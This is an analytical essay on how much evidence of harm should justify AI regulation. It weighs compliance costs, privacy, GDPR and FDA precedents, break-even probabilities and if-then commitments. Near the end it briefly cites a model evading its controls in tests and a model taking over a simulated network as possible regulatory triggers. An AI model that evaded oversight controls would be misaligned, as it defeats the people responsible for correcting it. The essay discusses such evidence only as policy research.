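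In the United States, the evidence of harm that courts require depends on which right a rule affects. A ban that costs an industry billions of dollars can therefore be easier to defend than one that costs it almost nothing. For example, a state might prohibit training any model above a certain size because experts forecast a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If courts regard training as ordinary economic conduct, that forecast would probably be enough to justify the ban. A much narrower rule against chatbots that flatter teenagers might need proof that the flattery causes harm, because the rule restricts speech.

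An EU court would look more closely at the alternatives. In the epidemic study, experts thought that safeguards on models and DNA orders would remove about two-thirds of the risk. A government that banned the models outright would have to explain why the remaining third justified the extra burden.

Even strong evidence of harm does not justify a ban that covers too much. Fake sexual images have hurt many people, and Minnesota has banned the "nudification" technology that makes them. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has sued to block the law. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, condemn such apps but think the law is probably unconstitutional because it is so broad. A state can fix that problem by narrowing the law, without new research.

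### What it costs in liberty to gather the evidence

Collecting evidence can itself restrict liberty, because counting harmful conversations with chatbots requires monitoring private ones. Suppose a law required OpenAI staff to review every conversation that the company's software flagged for suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users and one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary users, staff would read the private messages of about 800,000 people a week who were not planning suicide. Some users would stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who needed help.

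Governments may also face legal limits on such monitoring. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and courts can treat a company that searches on government orders as the government's agent. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of nearly everyone's calls and internet connections for at least six months. The judges accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, but found that the directive went further than strictly necessary. The directive did not even cover the content of messages, which a search for dangerous conversations would have to examine.

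Regulators can reduce this intrusion on privacy by collecting totals instead of transcripts. They can also focus on AI agents in developers' own tests, since those agents' logs usually don't contain users' private thoughts.

Compulsory tests mainly affect developers. A developer may have to show its weights and methods to outsiders, and each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest police demands for their guest records before a neutral decision-maker. An AI company could ask for the same protection, except perhaps in an emergency. Compulsory tests could also harm users, because officials with deep access to a chatbot could pressure the company to change its answers on politics. Officials would have less opportunity to do this if independent evaluators tested for a fixed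 list of dangers on the company's own computers.

Acting on a forecast of harm restricts people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 100,000 people use a model for advanced virology and ten of them would misuse it. If the developer has to block the subject for everyone, about 10,000 lawful users lose access for each dangerous one. The developer could check users' credentials instead, but then lawful users would have to give up their anonymity. Unlike a person accused of a crime, who can show that the accusation is false, these users cannot disprove a forecast about what other people might do. An expiry date on the restriction would at least require the government to look at the evidence again.

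### The liberty of people whom AI harms

People harmed by AI systems can lose liberty too. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, by a legal scholar, criticizes policymakers for treating regulation as a trade-off between the risks of AI and the risks of regulating it. It proposes starting from the interests that AI can threaten, including privacy, equality, safety, and autonomy. A man loses his liberty if police arrest him because of a faulty face-recognition match. A woman who leaves social media because somebody is spreading fake sexual images of her loses an opportunity to speak.

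The government still needs evidence that its rule would prevent such losses. If a chatbot's flattery does not harm teenagers, banning it restricts speech without making any teenager freer.

American constitutional law treats the two kinds of loss differently. The First Amendment restricts the government, so the woman cannot use it against the company whose software made the images. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require states to protect people from private violence. If the company challenges a law against such software, the court considers her loss only as part of the state's justification for the law.

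The European Court of Human Rights sometimes requires governments to protect people from each other, so a government can lose a case for regulating too little. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), the court ruled that Sweden had failed to protect the private life of a 14-year-old girl whose stepfather had hidden a camera in a bathroom to film her naked. Swedish courts had acquitted him because secret filming was not in itself a crime.

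## Measuring what regulation costs innovation

Rules about AI can also raise developers' costs, delay useful products and prevent others from being built. Suppose a government requires the developer of the dosing chatbot to run a trial with patients before release. The developer pays for the trial and earns nothing from the chatbot until it ends. A startup that cannot afford a trial may never build its own chatbot. Patients go without the good advice either chatbot would have given them. The developer can find the cost of the trial in its accounts, but the other losses depend on what would have happened without the rule.

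Claims about these losses need the same scrutiny as claims about harm. *Rules for Robots*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, says regulators should show that a problem is substantial and usually systemic before they act, rather than rely on a few isolated examples. By that standard, one product's absence is weak evidence about the effects of regulation. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) mentions that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Meta has an interest in looser rules, so its explanation needs checking. Europeans could also use other companies' models, so they lost only the difference between Meta's model and the next best one.

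### What the EU's AI Act costs companies

Three estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules differ mainly in what they assume a company already does:

| Estimate | Who produced it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| About €10,000 per company | The European Commission, in 2021 | The company already follows standard business procedures |
| Up to 17% of the cost of an AI system | Moritz Laurer and colleagues, in research for the Commission | The company has none of the required procedures |
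| Up to €400,000 | Apparently the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization takes money from technology companies | A small company sets up a new quality management system |

For a system that costs €200,000 to build, 17% is €34,000, more than three times the first estimate. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeat the two higher figures without stating these assumptions. The Commission also expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, so none of the figures describes what the act costs a typical AI company.

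All three are predictions. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that there are "no reliable calculations" of what companies spend to comply, because most of the act did not yet apply. The predictions also leave out what companies spend on avoiding the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that high costs encourage companies to get around the act's requirements while technically complying. A company might pay lawyers to redesign a product so that it no longer counts as high-risk, which would not necessarily make anyone safer.

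Estimates for California's SB 53 are scarcer. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature covers the state's own expenses and calls the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules "unknown but potentially significant". Developers' costs are probably lower than they would have been under SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the newer law drops annual outside audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of what the developer spent on computing power for the model, which would be $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing power.

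### The figures behind the Omnibus delay

When the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, it estimated that this would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year. The calculation has three steps:

1. In 2021 the Commission had estimated that the rules would cost all companies together €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million to verify that they complied.
2. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late. In a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the act early, 20% expected their costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The others gave no figure.
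3. The Commission took the average increase to be 34% and applied it to the total from the first step.

The survey had 44 responses, but the exact percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered this question. The average of 34% also seems to count the 40% of companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57% and the savings to between €113 million and €340 million. But companies that wanted a delay had a reason to exaggerate, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

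A research briefing for the European Parliament gives the total savings from the proposed changes to the AI Act as up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of this comes from removing companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, not from the delay. The Commission assumed that removing this duty would save €1,000 at each of about 222,750 companies. If the duty cost €100 per company, the saving would be about €22 million instead of €223 million.

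These are savings to companies, not net benefits to society. They do not account for any harm that high-risk systems may cause during the EU's 16-month postponement of the rules for stand-alone systems. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying that its amendments were technical.

The missing standards were a better argument for the delay than the cost estimate. The European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline, and many countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. A company can reasonably object to a duty if nobody can tell it how to comply. However, consumer groups and some standards bodies warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

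### Reports, tests and shutdowns

The cost of a rule depends greatly on the evidence it demands:

| Requirement | Direct cost | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | About €440 in staff time | Legal advice, software, and time taken from fixing the problem |
| Run a laboratory trial | $1.9 million for the trial with 153 novices | The delay, if the developer has to wait for the result |
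| Halt a model for two weeks | $140 million in lost sales, if the model earns $10 million a day | Losses to customers whose work depends on the model |

The European Commission's €440 estimate is for reporting a cybersecurity incident and assumes that each report takes 12 hours. Small and medium-sized companies estimated the full cost at €500 to €35,000. In the earlier example of a low reporting threshold, the developer files 1,000 mostly trivial reports a year. At €440 each, they would cost €440,000, much less than one laboratory trial.

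The total cost of a reporting duty also depends on how many companies obey it. EU companies filed 1,340 cybersecurity reports in 2024, which would have cost them about €590,000. The Commission calculates that the cost would be about €83 million if all 160,000 companies under the main cybersecurity law reported every incident. That estimate relies on a survey by Cloudflare, which sells protection against cyberattacks and has an interest in showing that they are common.

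Testing can cost much more if a developer has to wait for a trial as slow as the one with novices before it releases a model. A legislature can reduce this cost by allowing release while the trial continues, but the public bears the risk until it ends. An order to halt a model costs the most, and part of that cost falls on customers who did nothing wrong.

### Apps after the GDPR

The best-known attempt to count the products that a technology law prevented concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Each quarter they recorded which apps were available and estimated how many people used them.

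About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. Janßen and colleagues often discovered a new app only months after its launch, which could have made recent launches seem rarer than they were. They corrected for this by comparing apps they had found within the same number of quarters after launch.

The apps that disappeared had few users and together accounted for only about 3% of the market. The new apps that were never released probably matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so a law that deterred them from releasing weak apps also kept some popular ones from being released. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would get about a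 third less benefit from apps. This estimate assumes that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps and prevented good and bad ones at random, and it leaves out the value of better privacy.

The study's main weakness is its lack of a control group. The GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, so it affected developers worldwide. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues think the law's effects spread to those countries. But the figures would look the same if something else had removed apps everywhere.

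Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google began clearing outdated apps from its store in 2018. On a single day that March, 116,654 apps disappeared, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total number in its store did not drop in the same way. Janßen and colleagues found that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear as apps that did not, which is consistent with their explanation that the GDPR drove apps out. But Kollnig and Binns note that Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

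This criticism is stronger for the apps that disappeared than for the fall in new launches. Launches fell by about half in Apple's store too, which Google's cleanup cannot explain. But launches had started to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for it or because the app market was maturing. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in 11 said that because of the GDPR they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law therefore probably prevented some launches, but the study does not establish that it cut them by half.

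Other studies of the GDPR found effects that were smaller or did not last. Janßen and colleagues cite research in which companies could collect data on fewer customers, but the remaining customers became more valuable, which made up for the loss. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising services, fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, so researchers who stopped after a month could have mistaken a temporary drop for a permanent one.

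### Losses from delayed drugs

Economists have argued about similar losses in medicine for half a century. In 1962 Congress began to require drug companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was effective as well as safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman compared the benefits of the effective drugs that patients never got with the money they no longer wasted on ineffective ones, and estimated a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

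An essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy experts gave to studies of this kind. Economists also debated the method, beginning with a comment on Peltzman's study by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The number of new drugs clearly fell, but the law was not the only possible cause. Companies might already have found the easiest drugs to discover.

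Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something besides the American law was evidently making new drugs harder to find, though the law probably made the American decline worse.

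Losses from delay are hard to see because nobody can identify the victims, as with a banned chatbot. Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and its approval takes two years longer than necessary. About 2,000 people die who would have lived, but their death certificates list heart disease, and their families do not know that faster FDA approval could have saved them. If the agency instead approves a drug that kills 50 people, doctors may be able to trace the deaths to the drug. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

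The benefits of delay can be just as hard to see. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Nobody can identify the American children she protected, and we know the delay was worthwhile only because other countries had approved the drug. Kelsey acted under the older safety rules, so the case does not show that the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness was worthwhile.

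Waiting to approve a product sometimes does obvious harm, as it did with Covid vaccines in 2020, when people were dying of the disease every day. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the vaccines' accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits. Among AI products, robotaxis may be the closest equivalent. If they really cause 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, each month a regulator keeps them off the road results in avoidable injuries. There is no comparable figure for a general-purpose chatbot, which can prevent some injuries and cause others.

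A six-month delay is also worse for an AI model than for a drug if the developer would have replaced the model within a year. But users lose little if they can use a similar model in the meantime.

### Small companies and open models

Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company as for a small one. If writing a safety framework and keeping it up to date costs $3 million a year, that is 0.6% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, but 60% for one with $5 million. Small companies and individual developers also often lack the legal knowledge to interpret the AI Act. Some now use cheap online tools marketed as a way to identify which parts apply to them.

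California tries to protect small developers with SB 53's two thresholds, one for the computing power used to train a model and one for the developer's annual revenue. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advises companies to check whether they exceed each threshold.

Compute and revenue thresholds both have weaknesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that as computing power gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. A system's abilities also increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing, which they expect to be five to ten American firms at most. A spending threshold would also cover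 a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has no sales, which California's revenue threshold misses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on how people use AI can burden small businesses at least as much as rules on how developers build it, because rules on use raise costs for every company that adopts AI. A clinic that wanted to use the dosing chatbot might have to write its own risk assessment, and could decide against using the chatbot because of the extra work.

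Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot see how they use it or shut down their copies. A duty to monitor users or maintain a kill switch could therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights, even for a wealthy developer. Startups and university researchers who build on open models would lose them, even if the law did not mention these groups. The AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

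Critics of regulation often say that costly rules benefit large companies because smaller competitors cannot afford them. Evidence from the GDPR provides some support for this. Johnson and his colleagues found that websites were more likely to keep the largest technology suppliers, including Google, and that market concentration rose by 17%, though most of this effect faded by the end of 2018.

The argument that regulation protects large companies from competition is weaker for laws that exempt small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which suggests they didn't expect it to protect them. Rules with high thresholds may instead favor companies just below the threshold. The argument is more plausible for the AI Act's high-risk rules, which apply to small companies too.

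### Trust and liability

Supporters of regulation argue that it can encourage innovation. The briefing for the European Parliament describes work by Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who think the AI Act could increase public trust and give companies the legal clarity to innovate with more confidence. A hospital might buy the dosing chatbot sooner if an independent body had tested it and the law specified who would pay for a mistake. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured such an effect for the AI Act.

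Companies seem to value clarity. In the European Commission's survey, 75% of respondents named ambiguous requirements or a lack of guidance as a challenge. In a separate consultation, groups of all kinds asked for targeted changes to the act instead of a major overhaul. These answers suggest that clear rules are better for business than vague ones, but they are not evidence that companies innovate more with clear rules than with no rules.

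Better evidence comes from medical devices, where economists have compared patents before and after changes in liability. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, companies patented fewer medical devices. A hospital that has to pay for injuries has more reason to buy safer equipment, so manufacturers have more reason to invent it.

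In another study, though, Galasso and Luo found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after suppliers of the raw materials began to face a greater risk of lawsuits. Similarly, an AI developer that risked being sued over every product built on its model might stop supplying businesses such as the makers of medical chatbots. Liability can therefore encourage or discourage innovation, depending partly on who bears it.

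### The case for overriding state laws

American opponents of state AI laws mostly argue that different rules in 50 states would be too expensive to follow. Congress considered a moratorium on such laws in 2025 but did not pass it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In the order, he said that a patchwork of them made compliance harder, particularly for startups, but he did not estimate the cost.

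Supporters of a federal override also often mention that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. That number is a poor measure of the cost of compliance, because most bills never become law, and many of those that do affect only a few companies, such as the makers of political deepfakes. Counting news stories is a similarly poor way to measure harm.

The state laws that apply to frontier developers are so far fairly similar. Because New York and Illinois copied California's main definitions, a company that already has a safety framework for California can probably reuse most of it. The three states' reporting deadlines differ, but a developer can meet them all by following the shortest. A company that sells hiring software in many states may face much greater differences, so evidence about one group of laws may not apply to another.

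Replacing state AI laws with a federal one would not necessarily make regulation cheaper. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block the release of models it considered unsafe. A developer that had to withhold a finished model could lose far more than it saved by filing its reports in one place.

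Researchers will soon be able to measure part of the compliance cost of differing state AI laws. When the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, frontier developers will have been following California's for a year. If developers record the extra hours their staff spend on each new law, legislators will be able to see how much work a second or third set of similar rules adds.

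## How strong the evidence must be before regulators act

A regulator who knows roughly what a rule would cost can work out how likely a harm must be to justify it. If the rule costs little and the possible disaster is large, a chance of one in several thousand can be enough. A regulator who insists on seeing injuries first would not act on that chance, or even on a much larger one. The two regulators could agree on all the evidence and still make opposite decisions, because they have different standards for when to act.

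### The break-even probability

Suppose that a rule costs a certain amount each year and makes some disaster less likely. On average, it prevents damage equal to the reduction in the yearly probability multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause. Under cost-benefit analysis, the rule is worth having if:

**reduction in probability × loss > cost**

Dividing both sides by the loss gives the *break-even probability*, the smallest reduction in the chance of the disaster that would justify the rule:

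**break-even probability = cost ÷ loss**

To include deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, a regulator has to put a price on them. American agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists estimate from how much money people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $1,370 a year to do a job with an added 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $13.7 million for one expected death. The Department of Transportation uses this $13.7 million figure, in 2024 prices, and other agencies use somewhat different ones.

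SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk begins at 51 deaths or serious injuries, or at just over $1 billion in property damage. At $13.7 million each, 51 deaths come to about $700 million, so the two thresholds are similar in size if everyone dies. Suppose that a reporting rule costs developers and the state $20 million a year between them:

| Disaster | Loss | Break-even reduction in the yearly chance |
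|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | $700 million | 2.9 percentage points |
| Property damage at the threshold | $1 billion | 2 percentage points |
| An epidemic that kills 100,000 people | $1.37 trillion | 0.0015 percentage points |

A rule seldom prevents every disaster, so the yearly chance of a disaster must be higher than these figures to justify the rule. If the reporting rule would prevent one in ten disasters of either kind, the chance would have to be about 29% for the 51-death disaster, which few forecasters would defend, but only about 0.015% for the epidemic. The economic case for the rule therefore depends almost entirely on disasters far larger than SB 53's thresholds.

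The White House's guidance to federal agencies has long recommended this method for rules whose benefits are hard to estimate. The regulator doesn't need a precise forecast and only has to decide whether the true figure is above or below 0.015%. The median forecast for a human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%, about 20 times as high, although AI would account for only part of that. But a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less, so they disagree even about whether the risk is above the threshold.

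The civil courts' standard of "more likely than not" is a special case of the same reasoning. A rule that completely removes a danger breaks even at a 50% chance of harm if the loss would be twice the cost of the rule. If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost, the rule breaks even at a 0.1% chance. A legislator who wants proof that a catastrophe is more likely than not before adopting a cheap rule is therefore asking for far more evidence than cost-benefit analysis requires.

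### Waiting, irreversible harm and very large losses

Break-even analysis assumes that the government must decide now, but often it can wait and learn more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, it will cause $2 billion of damage, spread evenly over ten years, unless developers spend $300 million on safeguards. They can't get this money back if the model turns out to be harmless. A one-year trial costing $2 million would settle whether the model is dangerous.

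| Choice | Expected gain compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Require the safeguards now | 20% of $2 billion, minus $300 million = $100 million |
| Run the trial, then require the safeguards only if the model is dangerous | 20% of ($1.8 billion − $300 million), minus $2 million = $298 million |
| Run the trial, if safeguards would no longer work a year later | A loss of $2 million |

Requiring the safeguards now passes the break-even test, but running the trial first is much better, because the government will probably find out that it can save the $300 million. Economists call this advantage *option value*. Running the trial first is no longer better in the last row, where the developer is about to release the model's weights. Nobody can add safeguards after that, so the government has to act before the trial ends or not at all.

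Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described option value in 1974, using the example of building on wild land. Because construction was irreversible, the value of waiting counted in favor of protecting the land. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation can use this argument. A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, but a startup that closes because of a rule may never reopen, and companies that benefit from a rule will lobby to keep it. A legislature can make a rule easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date, but nobody can make a leak of weights easier to reverse.

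Waiting also has no value unless somebody uses the time to gather evidence. If the government in the example waited a year without running the trial, it would still put the chance of danger at 20% and would be $40 million worse off on average than if it had acted at once.

A government can reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster from which a country could not recover. People buy insurance for the same reason. The average customer pays in more than they get back, but a loss that ruins them is worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount.

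Break-even analysis stops being useful, though, when the harm is human extinction. Eight billion deaths at $13.7 million each come to about $110 quadrillion, so a $20 million rule would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 5.5 billion. Nobody can tell whether a rule lowers the risk by that much or raises it by the same amount, so the analysis could justify two contradictory rules. The value of a statistical life is also derived from small risks to individual workers, and there is little reason to think it still applies when everyone might die. A regulator could sensibly demand some evidence of a mechanism, such as a test in which a model evades its controls, before acting on a tiny probability.

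### Precaution and the worst case

Under the version of the precautionary principle that most countries endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not put off cost-effective measures merely because scientists are not fully certain. Someone who uses break-even analysis can accept this version, since deciding whether a measure is cost-effective still requires weighing its costs and benefits.

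A stronger version of the precautionary principle requires a developer to prove that its product is safe before selling it. This may be impossible for a general-purpose AI model, because no set of tests covers everything users might ask for. In a 2014 paper cited by Casper et al., Nassim Taleb and colleagues argue for reserving strict precaution for risks that could ruin everybody at once.

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely the outcomes are. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at virology. If the government allows the release, the worst outcome is that somebody uses the model to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If the government forbids it, the worst outcome seems to be that the developer loses money. A government following maximin would therefore forbid the release, whether the chance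 of the epidemic is 1% or one in a billion.

But the ban has a worse possible outcome than lost money. Scientists might need the model to stop a natural epidemic that could also kill 100,000 people, so the two options are tied under maximin. If somebody then imagines a slightly deadlier epidemic that only one option allows, maximin rejects that option, even if its epidemic is a thousand times less likely than the other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly objects that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk.

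John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, recommended it only when people have little idea of the probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and have alternatives that include outcomes they could not accept. A requirement to check the credentials of people who ask for advanced virology help might come close to meeting these conditions, because most users would lose very little. A ban on all frontier models would not, because people would care about the benefits they gave up.

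Governments can avoid part of this argument by choosing measures that are worthwhile for other reasons too. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts claims that AI agents act on their own motives, but accepts that criminals and governments could use AI tools to do terrible damage. It expects the necessary measures to be less sweeping than either side in the debate supposes. If hospitals spent $50 million a year on network security and prevented $40 million a year in losses from ordinary cybercrime, protection against AI-enabled attacks would have to justify only the remaining $10 million. For an attack that would cost $1 billion, the spending would break even if it cut the annual probability of the attack by 1 percentage point, instead of the 5 points needed without the other savings.

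### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The best-known calls for evidence-based AI policy mainly concern expensive rules. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024, in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". A ban on a type of model would presumably count as highly committal, because it costs a lot and is hard to undo. This position is reasonable under cost-benefit analysis, as long as the required standard falls when the possible loss is very large.

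Casper and colleagues think such calls make it too easy to do nothing. They point out that the 2024 article sets four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on the marginal risk of each, without making clear what would count as reaching them. Researchers had already published a large database and taxonomy of AI risks by then. A company that disliked regulation could accept the need for a taxonomy and then argue for years that the existing ones were not good enough.

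Casper and colleagues argue that the answer depends on what kind of rule a government is considering. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may build or release, while *process regulation* governs how they work and what they document. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring companies to print the ingredients on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures and find that all seven jurisdictions they examined could do much more.

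By 2025 Bommasani's group had moved some way toward this view. They said policymakers should not stay idle while evidence is limited, and recommended encouraging tests before release, requiring large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitoring harm after release. But they still worry more about governments committing themselves to costly rules on weak evidence, while Casper and colleagues' main worry is that demands for evidence will block even the rules that would supply it.

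*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, shows that people who want evidence-based policy can accept evidence from before anyone is hurt. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the report, also co-authored both articles by Bommasani's group. The report draws on empirical research, historical analysis, modeling, and simulations. According to TIME, it calls some recent AI developments "currently benign" but also "concrete empirical evidence" of behavior that could foreshadow harm. Such behavior would not have met Lofgren's 2024 demand for evidence of harm.

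The California report calls on governments to intervene early to limit harm that may be irreversible (GovTech, *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits*). It also calls for rules that are proportionate to the risk and not so burdensome that they curb innovation (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). These principles fit the economic reasoning about irreversible losses, but they don't specify how much evidence would justify how large a burden. According to TIME, the report does not advocate any specific policy.

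Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, sets a stricter condition. In a 2024 essay quoted by Casper and colleagues, he argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. He thought discussion of these risks still rested mostly on research questions and hypotheticals. Laws against fraud and hacking already apply to people who use AI, so a new rule aimed at a danger that existed before AI might add costs without making anyone safer.

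Casado's condition does not specify when the government would understand enough. The laboratory trial with 153 novices measured marginal risk directly and took more than a year, yet its results were still consistent with AI more than doubling the novices' chance of success or cutting it by three-quarters. A regulator who waited for a clear result might wait through several generations of models. Outsiders also cannot measure the marginal risk of an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. Casado's condition is therefore an argument for process rules that require such access, though he did not present it as one.

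### The tobacco precedent

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with the history of tobacco regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The US surgeon general had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. Casper and colleagues describe a similar pattern of denial and delay over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Bommasani and colleagues also warn about tobacco companies that used inconclusive studies to exaggerate doubt.

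The tobacco and fossil fuel precedent is good evidence that an industry may ask for more research to delay a rule. It also supports making companies disclose what they know, because those companies withheld damaging findings. It is weaker evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is. By 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had died of lung cancer, whereas nobody has died in an epidemic known to have started with AI. Someone who asks for more evidence of such an epidemic may be sincerely uncertain.

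The warnings in these examples also all turned out to be right, whereas those about saccharin mostly did not. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban this artificial sweetener after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that saccharin causes the rats' tumors in a way that does not apply to people, and Congress removed the label requirement in 2000. Shoppers read a misleading warning for more than 20 years, but people with diabetes kept a sweetener that the ban would have taken away. This history supports Casper and colleagues' distinction between kinds of rule better than tobacco does, because the mistaken label did much less harm than a ban would have done.

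### When process rules are expensive

The argument for adopting process rules early depends on the rules being a small burden. Incident reporting is a small burden, but a laboratory trial that delays a release by a year is not, and neither is a duty to monitor users that prevents anyone from releasing open weights.

A 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal shows how a procedural rule can become a substantive one. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before release or pay steep daily fines. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Although the bill is written mainly as a duty to submit to tests, in practice a developer could not sell its model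 until the government had finished testing it.

If a developer may release a model even when it cannot produce the required evidence or the evidence is bad, the rule only produces information. Otherwise, the rule restricts what developers can release, and legislators should demand the stronger evidence they would want for a ban.

Process rules also do not reduce danger by themselves. The $2 million trial in the example was valuable because the government would require safeguards if the result was bad. If legislators would never require them, whatever the trial showed, the money would be wasted. Supporters of a reporting duty should therefore be able to name a decision that the reports could change.

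Process rules can also do less visible harm by blocking other protections. In 1965 Congress responded to the evidence on smoking with a process rule that required a warning label on cigarette packs. The same law prevented states from requiring different warnings on the packs. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a later version of the law also blocked some lawsuits by smokers who said that companies had failed to warn them. A weak federal disclosure rule for AI could similarly leave the public with less protection if it replaced stronger state laws.

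### If-then commitments

Governments can also agree in advance on what evidence would make them act. Such an *if-then commitment* might require a developer to restrict who can use a model if a trial shows that the model greatly increases a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus.

People who disagree about the danger can support the same commitment, because it guarantees action if models reach the trigger and costs almost nothing beyond the tests if they don't. Bommasani and colleagues recommended this approach in 2025, noting that governments already use it in fiscal, climate and disaster policy.

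A company that sets its own trigger can choose a threshold that it expects to reach late or that leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI, for example, wrote its own definition of a Critical hacking ability. The trigger also has to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that could take over a simulated network more than half the time. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%. With that result, the developer would have to add the safeguards if it had to show that the model was below the trigger, but not if someone else had to show that the model was above it.

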